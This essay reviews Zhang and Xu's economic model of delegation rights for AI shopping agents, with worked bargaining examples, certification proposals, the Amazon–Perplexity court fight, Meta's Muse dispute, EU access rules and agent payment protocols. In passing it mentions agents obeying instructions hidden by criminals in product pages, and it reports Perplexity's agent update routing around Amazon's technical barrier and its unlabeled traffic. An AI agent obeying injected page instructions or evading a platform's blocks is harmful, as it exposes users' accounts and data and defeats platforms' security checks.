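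*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) applies the property-rights theory of the firm to this problem. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software use the account on their behalf. The software could do only what the user may already do by hand, and the user could withdraw permission at any time. The right would not let an agent take over the account, copy the platform's data at will or demand a special interface.

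The model has a user, an agent supplier and a platform. Each first makes an investment that no contract can specify. The user works out instructions and ways to check the agent, the supplier adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform builds login and fraud-detection systems. The three then bargain over how to divide the gain.

Zhang and Xu assume that each party receives its Shapley value. This is the amount a party adds to the deal's value by joining, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

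Suppose the user, the platform and the supplier can together create 12 more than the user would get by shopping by hand, and the supplier must first spend 5. If the platform can veto the agent, there is no gain until all three have joined, so the last to join is credited with the full 12. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each receives 4 on average. The supplier would therefore lose 1 by investing and does not invest, although investing would have created a net gain of 7.

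If the law protects the agent's access, the user and the supplier can create the value of 12 without the platform's consent. Each arrives after the other in half of the orders, so each receives 6 and the platform receives nothing. The supplier now earns 1 after paying for its investment, so it invests.

Protection may not be this complete, because a platform could admit the agent and then slow it down or keep redesigning its pages. Let *V* be what all three can create, *w* what the user and the supplier can create without the platform's cooperation, and *m* what the user and the platform can create without the outside agent. If the supplier and the platform can create nothing without the user, the supplier receives

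(2*V* + *w* − 2*m*)/6.

| Situation, with *V* = 12 | User | Supplier | Platform | Does the supplier spend 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform can veto | 4 | 4 | 4 | No |
| Full protection (*w* = 12) | 6 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Protected but poor access (*w* = 3) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | No |
| Full protection, platform has its own agent (*w* = 12, *m* = 6) | 7 | 4 | 1 | No |

Each extra unit of *w* adds only a sixth of a unit to the supplier's share, so without a rival agent the supplier invests only if *w* is at least 6. A platform's own agent can also discourage the investment, even where access is fully protected. In the last row, the outside agent would still add 6 at a cost of 5.

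Full protection leaves the platform with nothing in the second row, so it has little reason to maintain the store on which the 12 depends. Zhang and Xu's model largely leaves out this problem because it assumes that *w* does not depend on what the platform has invested. Shahidi and colleagues do address it, warning that platforms may spend too little on data quality if agents use their data without paying.

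### When a platform has good reason to refuse

Suppose the agent also causes 8 in harm to people outside the deal, for example by exposing messages that other people sent to the user. With protected access, the supplier still receives 6 and invests, but society loses 1 (12 − 5 − 8 = −1).

A veto prevents this loss only because it makes the investment unprofitable. If the agent cost just 3 and did 10 of harm, the supplier would invest even under a veto. The three parties would share the 12, and society would again lose 1. A platform's refusal protects other people more reliably when the platform bears some of the harm.

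Platforms often have security or privacy reasons to refuse a user's agent. A store may have to refund purchases that a thief makes with a stolen password, and it catches thieves partly by looking for behavior that seems automated. Honest agents also behave this way, which makes the signal less useful. An agent can also follow instructions that a criminal has hidden in a product page. On a messaging service, the user can consent to an agent reading their messages, but the people who wrote to them have not agreed to it.

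Automated visitors also cost money to serve. If each page costs a tenth of a cent, a person who loads 20 pages per purchase costs the platform 2 cents, and an agent that loads 500 costs it 50 cents. This may justify charging agents for access rather than banning them. But if the platform can set the charge after the supplier has invested, the supplier can lose as much as it would from a veto.

Agents may also ignore advertising, which can reduce a platform's revenue. That loss is not a security problem, although the revenue may have paid for lower prices or free delivery. Zhang and Xu note that a restriction can both protect safety and shut out competition, which makes it hard for an outsider to judge a platform's motive.

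### What certification could fix

Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a third system, between platform control and user control. Agents that meet a published safety standard would get protected access, but the platform could still refuse any others. The standard could require records of what the agent did, limits on how often it loads pages, and a way for the user to cancel its access immediately.

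Suppose the supplier can spend 0.5 on safeguards that reduce the harm in the example from 8 to 1. With unconditional protection, the supplier has no reason to pay for them. If protection depends on the safeguards, the supplier spends 5.5 in total, receives 6 and makes a profit of 0.5. Society gains 12 − 5.5 − 1 = 5.5.

If the safeguards cost 2, the supplier would lose 1 by meeting the standard, although society would still gain 4. Someone else would then have to pay part of the cost, and Zhang and Xu suggest subsidies or reduced liability for suppliers that comply.

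If a certifier wrongly rejects a safe agent, the supplier has to bargain with a platform that can veto the agent, and receives 4 instead of 6. When safeguards cost 0.5, the supplier invests in them only if the chance of a wrongful rejection is at most 25 percent. Certifiers can also approve unsafe agents by mistake. If safe agents always pass, a supplier does better to skip the safeguards once unsafe agents pass more than 75 percent of the time.

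A certifier can also serve the wrong interests. A platform knows its own systems best, but if it certifies its rivals' agents, it can fail them and so regain its veto. Large agent suppliers might favor an expensive test, because a $1 million certification costs $1 per user for a company with a million users and $100 for one with 10,000. A government agency might be more neutral but too slow to keep up with the technology. Zhang and Xu lean toward independent auditors under public oversight where the platform competes with the agents, along with a right of appeal and a requirement that platforms document why they refuse an agent.

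Zhang and Xu also simulate the three systems. The supplier's investment is 1.01 under platform control, 1.08 under user control and 1.96 under the best certification standard, compared with an ideal of 1.89. The share of the possible social gain lost is 19.5, 17.5 and 9.5 percent, respectively. They chose the inputs to illustrate the model, and they stress that the results, including dollar figures for a case patterned on Amazon and Perplexity, are not estimates of any real dispute.

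The simulations probably overstate the benefits of certification. The best standard is stricter than the supplier would meet without extra incentives. The model also uses a single number for the agent's ability and its safety, so a rule that forces the supplier to spend more on safety also makes the agent better at its job. Nearly all of the simulated gain in the Amazon-like case comes from this better performance, and very little from reduced harm. If keeping audit records does not improve an agent's shopping, the gain would be smaller. Even with these assumptions, certification beats both alternatives for only about 17 percent of the range of standards tested.

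### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

Zhang and Xu use two disputes to motivate the model. One began in December 2025, when the Chinese company ByteDance released a phone assistant, Doubao, that could operate other apps, including Tencent's messaging service WeChat. Some users soon had trouble logging in to WeChat, and ByteDance switched off the assistant's WeChat functions.

The other dispute, between Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity, went to court. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow such agents in its store, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant's traffic, which would have let Amazon recognize and block it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to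 marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to get around it.

In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of putting customers' data at risk and making their shopping worse. For example, it said Comet did not offer to add products to an existing delivery. Perplexity replied that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon was also developing its own shopping agents, according to the same article.

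Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the browser maker Mozilla supported Perplexity in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The publishers' group News/Media Alliance (2026) filed a brief supporting Amazon.

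On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit set the order aside. Amazon had relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which applies to anyone who accesses a computer without authorization. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who gains access. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains why the technical design mattered. Comet runs on the user's computer. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions in return, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. A court might treat an agent that runs entirely on its supplier's servers differently.

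The judges also considered Perplexity's substantial investment in the product when they weighed the hardship of a ban, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*. This gives some protection to a supplier whose investment is already sunk. But Amazon had refused permission before the launch, so it had not encouraged Perplexity to invest and then changed its mind. If courts gave such spending much weight, suppliers would have a reason to build before asking permission.

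The ruling leaves Amazon other ways to keep agents out. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) quotes the judges as limiting their decision to the meaning of "access" in this case, and the post's editor, Eric Goldman, points to a footnote that lets Amazon regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

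Ten days later, Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Users saw a message saying that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objected that the agent does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords without seeing them. Amazon compares itself to a restaurant that can decide whether to work with a food delivery app. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

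US law in late 2026 thus matches neither of Zhang and Xu's simple systems. Perplexity has a good defense against the hacking claim, but the ruling does not require Amazon to admit Perplexity's agent. Terms of service also put the risk on the user, who could lose an account along with its order history and subscriptions. A user who expects this has less reason to teach an agent how to shop on Amazon, even if the agent's supplier never raises its price.

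### Rights of access

Zhang and Xu point out that under European rules that let people take their data elsewhere, a platform can hand over all of a user's data and still ban agents from the account. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by requiring the largest platforms to let companies authorized by a user access that user's data continuously and in real time. An agent could use this right to read past orders but not to place a new one.

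Banking comes much closer to certified delegation. The EU's second Payment Services Directive, which took effect in 2018, requires banks to let licensed companies start payments from a customer's online account with the customer's consent. A bank can deny access only for objective, documented reasons related to fraud or unauthorized use, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. The directive does not cover accounts at online stores.

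### Who controls the protocols

Platforms that want to admit agents need a shared way to recognize them and accept their orders and payments. Several companies have published protocols (technical rules that any developer can follow) for this.

| Protocol | Introduced by | What it does | Who can still turn an agent away |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Internet Engineering Task Force, 2012 | Gives software limited permissions that the user can cancel | The platform that issues the permissions |
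| Agent Payments Protocol | Google, 2025 | Uses digital signatures to record what the user authorized | The store or the payment company |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe, 2025 | Passes an order and payment from an AI assistant to a store | The store |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa, 2025 | Lets a store check that Visa has approved an agent | Visa or the store |
| x402 | Coinbase, 2025 | Lets software pay for each request to a website | The website, through its price |
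| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google, Shopify and several retailers, 2026 | Connects agents to stores from product search to after-sales service | The store |

These protocols answer some of the platforms' objections. A signed record can show that the user approved a purchase of up to $100, and payment for each request can cover the cost of serving an agent. Anyone can build an agent that follows an open protocol, but a store that uses the same protocol can still reject it.

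Like other shared standards, these protocols can still reduce hold-up. Suppose adapting an agent to one store costs the supplier 5 and earns it 4, as in the veto example, while adapting the agent to a protocol costs 8 and works at ten such stores. The supplier then spends 8 to earn 40. Each store can still refuse the agent, but one refusal loses the supplier only 4.

That advantage depends on who controls the protocol. If one company must approve every agent that uses it, each deal needs that company's consent too, which makes it a fourth party. An equal split then gives the supplier 3 per store instead of 4, or 30 across all ten stores. The supplier still invests, but one refusal by that company would shut it out of every store. Google and Anthropic have given the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit, control of two other protocols, one for communication between agents and one for connecting them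 to software tools. This makes it harder for one company to change the rules for its own benefit, but a payment network can still decide which agents to approve.
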